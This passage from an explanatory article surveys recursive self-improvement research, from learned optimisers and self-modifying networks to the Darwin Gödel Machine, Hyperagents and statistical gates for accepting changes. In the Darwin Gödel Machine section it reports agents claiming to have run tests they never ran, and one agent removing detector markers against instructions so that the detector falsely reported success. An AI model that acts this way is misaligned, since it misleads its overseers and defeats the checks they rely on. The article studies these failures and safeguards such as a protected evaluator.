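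Proofs are easier here because *f* has a short formula and is nearly symmetrical. The loss of a real network depends on billions of weights and a huge set of examples, and there is no reason to expect short proofs about distant weights. It is also possible to cross the hump without a proof. Someone could try −1 and compare the two losses, or a long step might cross by luck. With a step size of 0.2, the first step lands at −0.06 and descent continues to the lowest point, though the lemma doesn't cover that first step. With a step size of 0.5, the first step lands at −2.4, where the loss is about 20.9.

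The hump also shows that the current loss reveals little about later steps. The loss is 0.0100 at 0.05 and 0.0101 at 0.10, but descent from 0.05 moves left and ends at a loss near −1.31, while descent from 0.10 moves right and ends at a loss near −0.71.

### When training is self-modification

Training becomes self-modification when the network takes over part of what the engineers' program normally does. The network might produce the examples or rewards it learns from, calculate the weight changes, or rewrite its own weights while it runs. In nearly all existing systems, people still choose an outer loss, which defines what counts as better, and an outer training loop, which makes the network good at changing itself.

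### Models that write their own training data

A self-rewarding language model judges its own answers, and training reinforces the ones it rated highly. The method relies on the observation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) object in *Self-Adapting Language Models* that the model's current ability to evaluate limits what it can learn this way. The experiment by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, in which a model learned from its own judge, is an example.

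Zweiger and colleagues built a system called SEAL, in which the model writes its own training data but questions from outside decide whether the data helped. In their main test, one round goes like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits", each a set of statements that follow from the passage.
2. For each self-edit, a standard fine-tuning program trains a copy of the model on those statements.
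3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The outer loop trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one whose copy improved most.

The outer loop then discards the copies. During this training, the model's changes to itself are only trials, and the outer loop makes the lasting change.

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of 50 passages each on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. They then measured the percentage of questions it answered correctly, first after training on one passage at a time and then after training on 200 together:

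| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage itself | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before outer training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Much of the gain comes from simply rewriting the passage, which the model could already do before outer training. Learning to write better self-edits adds 7.3 points for a single passage but only 2.8 for 200 passages. After two rounds of outer training, SEAL's self-edits became better training data than text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, but further rounds brought diminishing returns.

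In a second test, on visual puzzles, the model wrote each self-edit by choosing from a menu of training settings, such as the step size, and ways to transform the examples. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B, solved none of the puzzles without changing its weights. Its self-edits succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts (20%) before outer training and 29 of 40 (72.5%) afterwards. The sample was small, with five attempts on each of eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that some human-designed configuration could solve. The model learned to find good settings where they existed, which is much easier than inventing a new way to learn.

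When the model kept its self-edits and moved on to new passages, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. The reward did not depend on earlier passages, so outer training did not penalize this decline. A gradient update can lower the loss on its own data and still damage other abilities. This forgetting matters for recursive self-improvement because self-edits change the same weights that hold the model's skill at writing self-edits and the effects of any safety training.

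SEAL also needs people to supply questions for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while it can still see the passage. That would let it learn from far more text but remove the outside check that distinguishes SEAL from a self-rewarding model.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that self-edits in both SEAL's experiments and its own only produce data and training settings. A fixed procedure then turns these into weight changes. In principle, a self-edit could be any program, including one that collects data or rewrites the code around the model.

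### Networks that calculate the changes

A learned optimiser takes over that procedure. In one common design, a small network looks at each weight of the network in training, the target network, along with information such as its current slope and an average of recent slopes. It outputs a direction *d* and a magnitude *m*, and the new weight is

new weight = old weight − 0.001 · *d* · *e*<sup>0.001*m*</sup>.

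The outer loop adjusts the weights of the small optimiser network to lower the target network's total loss over a training run. It usually estimates the outer gradient by making small random changes to those weights and comparing the total losses of the resulting runs.

Unlike the descent lemma, this outer loss accounts for later changes. An update that lowers the loss now but causes problems 500 steps later scores badly. In this respect the outer loss is a little like a target theorem. But the outer loop only estimates later effects on the tasks it samples, and it excludes any effects after the run ends.

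A trained network can also learn without changing its weights. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used gradient descent to train recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Each network received the correct answer to each example one step late, so it could compare that answer with its prediction and adjust its internal state. After this training, the weights stayed fixed, and all further learning took place in the internal state.

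*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) tested whether a learned optimiser, once trained, could train new learned optimisers. It did so about as well as a hand-tuned setup using Adam, the standard hand-written update rule. This comparison is close to a swap test, since both trainers did the same job. The new optimisers got worse when their training continued past 10,000 steps, the length of the runs the first optimiser had trained on.

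In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used no hand-written optimiser. They started with ten learned optimisers whose weights were random, and used randomly chosen members of the group to train the others. About every three hours, a selection program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimiser that was training it. Progress was very slow at first, because the optimisers doing the training were as poor as the ones being trained. After some days they matched Adam with a single step size for all tasks. They were now better at training each other, so the group improved faster. After ten days on 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam even when its step size was tuned separately for each task.

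This is one of the clearest cases of gradient-based training that meets all three conditions for recursive self-improvement. The system is the group of optimisers and its selection program, and the part that improves also makes the later improvements. People still fixed the tasks, the structure of the optimisers, the method of estimating gradients and the rule for choosing winners. The comparison with Adam used the kinds of tasks on which the optimisers had trained, so it doesn't show that they would do as well on other kinds of tasks.

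*VeLO* (2022) trained a far more general optimiser and tried using it to train others, including another version of itself. It sometimes did better than the usual methods, but the optimisers it trained tended to become unstable. *VeLO* concludes that self-improving optimisers are "currently out of reach", because training an optimiser is too unlike the tasks on which the optimiser had learned. The result may differ from the one in 2021 because a population with a selection rule can drop members that go wrong. Metz and colleagues also thought that using a population made training more stable.

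Learned optimisers improved considerably in 2026, mostly through less ambitious designs. The earlier VeLO had failed on models with more than 600 million weights. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a small optimiser in 4.5 GPU-hours on four simple image tasks with pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. The optimiser then stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks it had learned on. It also handled a run of 50,000 steps, though its own training had used runs of at most 2,000.

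To achieve this, Moudgil and colleagues designed Celo2 to learn the update rule but let its users choose the step size. In the experiments, the researchers tried seven step sizes and kept the best. An earlier version that also learned how to vary the step size had not generalised to large tasks. Celo2 also reshapes the update to a whole matrix of weights, using a calculation from Muon, a recent hand-written optimiser.

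Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) studied how to train learned optimisers for long runs in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. A small error early in a run affects every later step, so learned optimisers are most likely to fail late. Yet the usual outer loop starts each practice run from the beginning and spends much of its time on the part the optimiser already does well. Their method, ELO, saves the target network at the point where its loss was lowest and restarts some practice runs from there.

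Training on these harder stretches made the outer training unstable, so ELO first trains the learned optimiser to imitate a hand-written one. At the start, the hand-written optimiser alone determines the target network's updates. ELO gradually gives the learned optimiser more influence until it is working alone, and then rewards it only for lowering the loss, so that it can surpass the hand-written one. For the version based on Celo2, Muon was the best optimiser to imitate.

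That version had a lower final loss than both Muon and AdamW, a variant of Adam, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. With 1.3 billion weights, Muon was still best. Results on a large image-recognition dataset showed why the measured loss is not the whole goal. With the variations of the training images that suited AdamW, learned optimisers overfitted, fitting the training images too closely and doing worse on new ones. They beat AdamW only when the training images varied more.

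These are strong results for learned optimisers, but they are not evidence of recursive self-improvement. Huang and colleagues trained the learned optimiser with a hand-written one, AdamW, in the outer loop and used Muon as the teacher.

### Networks that rewrite their weights as they run

The systems described so far separate the network that changes from the procedure that changes it, at least during each update. In 1993, Schmidhuber proposed removing this separation with a self-referential weight matrix. Each weight had an address, and the network could use its outputs to read or change any weight by its address, including the weights that controlled its later changes.

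Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, made this practical by changing many weights at once. At each step *t*, their layer multiplies its weight matrix *W* by the input *x* and produces four things: an answer *y*, a key *k*, a query *q* and a learning rate β. The key selects the part of the matrix to change, and the query selects what to change it towards:

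*y*, *k*, *q*, β = *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub>φ(*x*)

*v*<sub>old</sub> = *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub>φ(*k*)

*v*<sub>new</sub> = *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub>φ(*q*)

*W*<sub>*t*</sub> = *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + σ(β)(*v*<sub>new</sub> − *v*<sub>old</sub>) ⊗ φ(*k*)

Here φ rescales a list of numbers so that they are positive and add up to 1, and σ turns β into a number between 0 and 1. ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other, which gives one change for each weight in the matrix.

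For example, suppose the matrix has two columns, and the row that produces β is (0, 2). An input selects the first column, so β is 0 and σ(β) is 0.5. Suppose the key also selects the first column and the query selects the second. The update then moves the first column halfway towards the second, and the β row becomes (1, 2). If the same input is repeated, β is 1 and σ(β) is about 0.73, so the layer has raised its own learning rate. The update also changes the rows that produce keys and queries, so the next change may affect a different part of the matrix.

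This update is still a gradient descent step, with step size σ(β), where the loss is half the squared distance between *v*<sub>new</sub> and *W*φ(*k*) and *v*<sub>new</sub> is held fixed. In effect, the layer generates a training example and takes one step towards fitting it. The numbers in φ(*k*) add up to 1, so *K* is at most 1 for this loss, and a step size below 1 always satisfies the descent lemma. The step therefore always moves the layer's output closer to the target it generated, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that the target is useful.

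Outer training makes the targets useful by setting the starting matrix *W*<sub>0</sub>, which contains the only weights in the layer that ordinary gradient descent trains. Irie and colleagues tested how well the trained network learned to recognise new kinds of images from a few examples, compared with DeltaNet, a similar network in which a fixed set of weights generates the changes to another set. On a set of everyday photographs, both reached 47.0% accuracy with one example of each kind. With five, DeltaNet was slightly ahead, at 62.7% to 61.4%.

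The self-referential layer did better when the task changed partway through. The networks first classified handwritten characters, then photographs, without any signal that the task had changed. Both scored about 92% on the characters, but on the photographs the self-referential layer reached 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. One would expect an advantage here because only the self-referential layer can adjust the way it adapts.

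### Is self-reference necessary?

Theory gives a reason to expect only modest gains from letting a network rewrite its own weights. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) showed that a large enough network with fixed weights and a memory can imitate any self-referential network. It stores the other network's weights in its memory, calculates how they would change, and stores the new values. If an outer loop trains both kinds of network, the ability to rewrite weights doesn't allow any behaviour that a memory couldn't produce, though it may make training easier.

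Without an outer loop, meaning a separate procedure that improves the weights, a network has to be self-referential, or able to change all of its own weights, because any it couldn't change would keep their random starting values. Kirsch and Schmidhuber used no outer loop, so they started with random self-referential networks and let them rewrite themselves. A program stored the resulting versions and gave more running time to those that earned more reward.

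Kirsch and Schmidhuber first tried a game with two levers, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the networks always chose the right lever, but a search that made random changes and kept the best did just as well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than random search and learned to keep the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection favoured networks that were good at improving themselves. The comparison is not a swap test, because the two searches were soon modifying different networks.

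People still designed the network, the reward and the selection rule. Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe their experiments as minimal and leave open whether the selection rule is a simple outer optimiser. Either way, the outer loop no longer uses gradients. Instead, they used measured performance to distinguish good self-modifications from bad ones.

### Nested Learning and Hope

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues applied self-reference to much larger language models. They treat a model and its training as a set of nested learning processes, some of which update at every word and others rarely. Their model, Hope, has a self-modifying part followed by a chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds.

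The self-modifying part consists of small networks that act as memories. One stores content, and others produce the keys, the values to store, the learning rate η and a retention rate α, which controls how much old content to keep. Each memory *M* also produces its own target. In outline, it changes by the rule

*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(α*I* − η*kk*<sup>T</sup>) − η∇*L*.

The first term keeps most of the old content but removes some of what is stored under the key *k* (*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged). The second term is a gradient step towards the target. Memories that follow this rule also produce η and α, so the model can change how fast it learns and forgets as it reads.

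Behrouz and colleagues trained versions with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Hope had a perplexity of 14.39, compared with 15.60 for Titans, the earlier design it builds on, and 17.92 for a modern Transformer. Hope's average accuracy on a set of language and reasoning tests was 58.0%, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for the Transformer.

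They also removed parts of Hope to see which ones mattered. The full model had a perplexity of 12.24, which rose to 13.04 without the memory blocks and to 13.90 without the adaptable values, so the self-modifying part does contribute. On tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, Hope and the layer built by Irie and colleagues both scored 100%, while a Transformer failed. But an LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s that doesn't rewrite its weights, also scored 100%, so this ability doesn't require self-modification. Hope does train faster, because it can process chunks of text in parallel.

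Hope is still much worse than a Transformer at finding exact details in a long text. With several similar items hidden in 16,000 tokens, it retrieved the right one 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the Transformer. The experiments in which Hope learned new material with less forgetting also give little evidence about self-modification, because they used existing Llama models with only the memory blocks added.

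In both Hope and the earlier self-referential layer, an outer loop sets the state in which the model starts each new text. A change to the learning rate partway through a text can help the model learn from the rest of it, but the self-modifying part can't build on that improvement if the next text begins from the same state. Behrouz and colleagues used AdamW for the outer loop, with next-token prediction as the loss.

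By September 2026, researchers had extended the idea to vision. *VisionHOPE* (2026) puts Hope's self-modifying part into general image models and leaves out the memory blocks, which would require people to choose another learning objective. The self-modifications became unstable without restrictions, so *VisionHOPE* adds a mechanism that controls the step size. People may still have to keep a learning rate within safe limits even when the network produces it.

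### Schmidhuber's comparison

In the paper that introduced the Gödel machine, first posted in 2003 and revised in 2006, Schmidhuber compared it with gradient-based meta-learners, which are networks that learn how to learn by gradient descent. An earlier method of his undid changes that the rewards didn't support. He considered the Gödel machine's way of learning theoretically much more powerful, because the earlier method judged changes by experience and didn't necessarily favour provably optimal ones. He wrote that gradient-based meta-learners have similar drawbacks.

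The one-weight example supports Schmidhuber in principle. At 0.96 the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays there, even though a proof shows that a much better weight exists. This is the kind of trap he means when he claims that the Gödel machine has "no local maxima". But the machine escapes only if its searcher finds the proof. Until then it keeps running its initial solver, and if that solver uses gradient descent, it also stays at 0.96. Gradient-based meta-learners have already improved working networks, while nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

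Schmidhuber considered the two approaches compatible. He suggested using any of these methods, including the gradient-based ones, as the Gödel machine's initial solver.

A proof could also justify changes that gradient descent can't make. Gradient descent needs quantities that it can adjust by small amounts, such as weights or a learning rate. Deleting a line of code is a discrete change with no gradient, so an agent that edits its own program needs another way to decide which edits to keep.

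## Between proof and gradient: adopting changes that pass a test

A system can also keep a change because it improved performance on a test. This requires neither a proof nor a gradient, and the change can come from any source, such as a random edit, a person or a language model. The important part is the acceptance gate, the rule for adopting or rejecting a proposed change.

### Undoing changes that don't pay

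Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, lets a system change itself and judges the change afterwards. The system records when it made each change and keeps a copy of whatever the change replaced. From time to time, it calculates its average reward per unit of time since each change. These averages have to rise from the oldest change to the newest, and the oldest has to beat the average over the system's whole life. If they don't, the system undoes the newest change and checks again.

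Suppose a robot has earned 300 points in 100 hours. It made change A at hour 40, when it had 80 points, and change B at hour 70, when it had 200.

| Period | Points | Hours | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 300 | 100 | 3.00 |
| Since A | 220 | 60 | 3.67 |
| Since B | 100 | 30 | 3.33 |

B fails because 3.33 is below 3.67, so the robot restores what B replaced. A stays for now, but the robot will evaluate it again with more data at the next check.

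The reward since A includes the effects of every later change, so a change that helps the robot find better changes gets credit for them. The time since A includes hours spent on learning, so slow learning lowers the average. A Gödel machine's target theorem also covers later effects and lost time, but it concerns future reward, while the success-story algorithm uses only past reward. If bad weather sets in just after a good change, the robot may undo the change. It can't undo a change that breaks the undo procedure.

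### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that tests each change on a new copy of itself. They gave up on proofs because they thought most changes to an AI system could not, in practice, be proven to help. For example, a testing tool that helps an agent in one setup may confuse it in another.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and code around the model. At first the scaffold has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then goes like this:

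1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The edited copy, the child, takes a coding test.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

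Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems. SWE-bench Verified contains Python tasks that may require edits to several files, and Polyglot contains smaller tasks in several languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

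The best Polyglot agent did worse on the full set than on the 50 tasks. One likely reason is that the search picked it for its score on those 50, and part of that score was luck.

The agents learned to view a file by lines, to replace a piece of text instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose the best. These sensible engineering changes also helped other models. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when they switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

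The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the archive, the system always edited its latest working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. When the original agent made every edit, scores rose early and then levelled off. This suggests that the evolved agents were better editors as well as better programmers, though the experiment didn't directly compare original and evolved agents editing the same code.

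A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a large amount in fees for using the models.

One agent also gamed the measure used to score it. Agents sometimes claimed to have run software tests they had never run, and the researchers tried to fix this with the same loop, scoring agents with a detector that relied on special markers in their logs. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a page by Sakana AI, a company that took part in the project, reports that one agent removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector then falsely reported success.

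### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent with a high score isn't necessarily good at producing better agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system with how well agents' descendants eventually did. The correlation was at most 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Their own system judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the tests that the whole clade has passed and divides by the number the clade has taken. Suppose two agents have taken 60 tests each, and so have their two children:

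| | Agent's own passes | Children's passes | Agent's score | Clade's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 20 and 16 | 50% | 37% |
| Agent B | 24 | 33 and 36 | 40% | 52% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as the next parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. Like the success-story algorithm, the Huxley-Gödel Machine credits an ancestor for what came after it. The clade's score correlated with long-term results at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot.

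The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents more efficiently. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new child a batch of tasks, even if the child fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses one agent and one task at a time, so it can stop testing a weak agent early and return to an older one. On SWE-bench Verified, it found an agent that solved 56.67% of the tasks, beating both earlier systems, with 2.38 times less processor time.

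Wang and colleagues prove that if a system knew exactly how good the best future member of each clade would be, on average, it could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine about which changes to accept. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable, that each modification uses one unit of budget and that finding proofs requires no resources. The last assumption removes the original machine's main difficulty. The real system also has only an estimate, based on the descendants it has produced.

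### Letting the agent edit its editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine still uses a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn test results into instructions for the next edit. It also depends on testing agents in programming, because getting better at programming makes an agent better at editing its own code, which getting better at writing poetry would not do.

To remove both restrictions, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put two agents into one program. The task agent does the job under test. The meta agent can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. They tried this on two jobs outside programming: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward formula used to train a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores from five runs on tasks held back from the search:

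| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored 0 on paper review only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version could be chance, but they reached that level without anyone adapting them to each job.

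Zhang and colleagues also took meta agents that had evolved on these two jobs and gave them a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent and the evolved ones started from the same task agent, had 50 rounds each and could not change themselves. The median gain was 0 with the original meta agent and 0.620 with the evolved ones.

This is direct evidence that the improver had improved, which few studies provide. The evolved meta agents had learned to keep records of scores and notes on what had worked. One note recorded that the latest version had overcorrected and now accepted 94% of papers. However, the starting agent again scored 0 because of its answer format, so a meta agent that had already solved that problem elsewhere had a large advantage. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, the system that started with evolved agents reached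 0.640 and one that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The evolved agents had a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that improvement kept accelerating.

The language model's weights stay fixed in all three systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, changes its architecture and control logic but not the model, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own training script and so update the model, but they left this out because training is expensive.

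### Why a higher score is not enough

The simplest acceptance gate, which researchers call a greedy gate, adopts any change that scores higher than the current version. It often goes wrong because test scores depend partly on luck.

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50%, and a proposed change has no effect on it. If the old and new versions each take a fresh test of 60 tasks, the new one scores higher about 46% of the time. A greedy gate, which adopts any change that scores higher, has a 96% chance of adopting at least one of five such changes. A harmful change that lowers the true success rate to 48% still scores higher about 38% of the time.

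Choosing the best of many candidates makes this worse. If the agent produces 20 variants that are no better than itself, the highest score among them will typically be around 62% by chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing its most promising agents on more SWE-bench tasks, up to 200.

Reusing the same test causes a different error, which rerunning it cannot reveal. An agent that sees which of 200 questions it got wrong can change itself to answer those questions without getting better at others. Each such change raises its score on the 200 and widens the gap between that score and its real ability.

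### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The test limits the chance that a system ever adopts a change that brings no improvement, however long it runs.

Let *U*(*s*) be the average score that version *s* would get over all possible test cases. Each time the system tests a candidate against the current version, the designer sets an error level. On attempt *k*, a candidate that is no better than the current version must have at most a probability α<sub>*k*</sub> of passing. The designer also chooses a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and makes sure that the levels add up to no more than δ:

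α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ δ.

The theorem is that the probability of ever adopting a change that doesn't raise *U* is then at most δ.

The probability of a wrong adoption on attempt *k* is at most α<sub>*k*</sub>. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So the probability of at least one wrong adoption is at most α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + …, which is at most δ. This bound does not require the attempts to be independent, so it holds even though each candidate depends on what the system adopted earlier.

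An endless series of attempts can fit within a finite budget if the levels shrink fast enough. Wu and colleagues often use α<sub>*k*</sub> = δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. With δ = 5%, the first levels are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and all the levels add up to exactly 5%. Because the levels shrink, each attempt needs stronger evidence than the last.

One of their tests works like a series of bets. The gate starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and stakes a fixed fraction of it on the candidate in each comparison. If the stake is a quarter, a win multiplies the money by 1.25, a loss multiplies it by 0.75 and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. So a gate with a 2.5% error limit adopts the candidate if the money reaches 40. That takes 17 wins in a row, or more comparisons if the candidate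 loses any. The gate can check the total after every comparison and stop early without raising the risk of error.

The theorem depends on several conditions. The system has to finalise the candidate before the gate draws the test cases, so that the candidate can't be tailored to them. The gate has to count every attempt, including failed ones, and test the same thing that the system will install. For example, suppose a lower learning rate produces a better network. Testing that network can justify installing it, but it doesn't show that the lower rate will produce better networks in future. To show that, the gate would have to compare many new training runs. Justifying a better improver can therefore take far more testing than justifying a better product.

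If *U* stays the same throughout, the theorem also implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's true average score never falls. The score may never rise, however, because a gate that rejects every change also meets the condition. The theorem is much weaker than Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, because it compares two versions on one measure without accounting for whether a better change is worth waiting for.

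### What the tests caught, and what they missed

In Wu and colleagues' main simulation, a program calculates areas under curves by dividing each curve into intervals. It can change how many intervals it uses, and its score is the share of 36 curves for which the error is at most 0.001. Each of 2,000 runs considered 40 proposed changes. "Screening" means adopting a change if it did better on eight test cases. Under the next two gates, a change that passed screening also had to pass a stricter test, at a level of 5% every time for one gate and at the shrinking levels for the other.

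| Gate | Runs with at least one non-improving change | Average final score | Average number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Stricter test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Whenever a run with screening alone adopted changes that didn't improve the program, at least one of them made it worse. Still, these runs ended less than two points behind on average, presumably because later changes repaired most of the damage. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoided these mistakes but needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. The ordinary 5% test also avoided them, with fewer comparisons and a slightly better final score. This simulation therefore supports retesting promising changes but shows no benefit from a budget for the whole run. When the largest permitted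 error was 0.0001 instead, screening alone made no mistakes.

A more artificial simulation, with a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful changes, shows how a strict error budget can limit improvement. The 5% test accepted at least one non-improving change in between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs, compared with no more than 0.2% for the Statistical Gödel Machine. But nearly all the extra mistakes were useless changes rather than harmful ones. In the setting where helpful changes were small and their frequency was fixed, the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted an average of 0.32 helpful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the 5% test, and its total gain was about a quarter as large.

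Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on real training. They trained an image classifier on 100 kinds of pictures, then made three copies and continued training each with a different step size. They took the copy that did best on a development set and compared it with the current version in 25,000 fresh comparisons. Only the new version was right in 3,941 of them and only the old one in 954, so the gate adopted the new version. In the next round, the best copy had gained 0.43 points on the development set. But in the fresh comparisons, only the new version was right 401 times and only the old one 405 times, so the gate rejected the change.

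In a final check on pictures not used in these decisions, the original classifier scored 65.36%, the adopted one 77.35% and the rejected one 77.39%. Adopting the large improvement was correct. The rejected version was probably no worse than the adopted one, but the evidence didn't show that it was better. Two decisions are too few to check the theorem's error rate, which applies over many runs.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a system meant to improve forever will almost certainly adopt only a finite number of changes, even if good proposals never run out. The result assumes that each test case is a win or a loss, that the number of cases per attempt has a fixed maximum, and that the error levels add up to a finite budget, with each test meeting its level even when the candidate is better. Eventually the required evidence becomes stronger than the permitted number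 of cases can provide. The result doesn't establish when adoption will stop, and a system could avoid this limit by using larger tests over time.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

A designer may accept some mistakes in return for more progress. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate called TRUST, which guarantees that the expected share of bad changes among those the system adopts is at most *q*. A change counts as bad if it lowers the true score by at least ε. The designer chooses both *q* and ε.

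This lets TRUST relax the test after successes. In the experiments, *q* was 30%, so dividing the budget equally among the 30 rounds gives each round 1 percentage point. If the system has adopted nothing yet, TRUST tests the next candidate at a level of 1%. If it has already adopted four changes, the level can be 5%, because one mistake among five adopted changes is only 20%. A language model can also move more of the budget to candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if its choices are poor.

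TRUST reuses a pool of test questions and corrects for this by demanding more evidence when a question has appeared before. The guarantee assumes that reuse doesn't inflate scores by more than the correction allows. Gao and colleagues don't know how to calculate the right correction from data, although its size matters a great deal. Without a correction, 23.33% of the changes adopted in one of their settings brought no improvement. That share fell to 10% with a small correction and to zero with a larger one.

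The agents in the experiments edit their own prompts, memory and workflow. The experiments paired three sets of tasks with two language models, and each of the six combinations had five runs of 30 rounds. The table shows averages over all six. PACE is an earlier gate that limits the error in each round separately.

| Gate | Adopted changes that brought no improvement | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|
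| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, better of two versions | 0% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 |

TRUST made far fewer mistakes than the greedy gate, but it finished only 1.2 points ahead on average, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. TRUST's clearer advantage was stability, as its largest fall in score during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 4.96 for the greedy gate. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine together adopted only three changes across all their runs, so they made almost no mistakes but also barely improved.

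The 2.78% figure is an experimental result, and it is far better than what the theorem guarantees. Gao and colleagues set ε to 10 points, so the theorem allows an expected 30% of adopted changes to lose 10 points or more, and it sets no limit on how many lose 9. The 2.78% counts every adopted change that brought no improvement, however small the loss.

### Choosing between the guarantees

The two guarantees would still differ even with the same limit and the same definition of a bad change. Suppose the limit is 5% and a system adopts 20 changes in every run. Under TRUST's guarantee, each run could include one bad change. Under the Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee, at least 19 runs in 20 would include no bad changes.

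The stricter guarantee makes sense when one mistake could be permanent, for instance if a change might disable the system's ability to repair itself. For an agent that edits its own prompts, and whose earlier versions people can restore, limiting the share of mistakes seems better. A very strict test can also do harm by holding back repairs.

Neither guarantee covers whether a change will lead to better changes later, since both concern the score of the version under test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A gate that required an improvement at each step would probably have ended that line, unless those two had passed by luck. Such a gate is better suited to the end of a search, when people choose which agent to use, than to the search itself, where a weaker agent may become a useful ancestor.

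### The part that has to stay fixed

These guarantees hold only if the changes can't affect the test. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the test data, the code for the statistical test and the record of the remaining error budget in a protected layer. The agent can change its model, training procedure or task code, but nothing in this layer.

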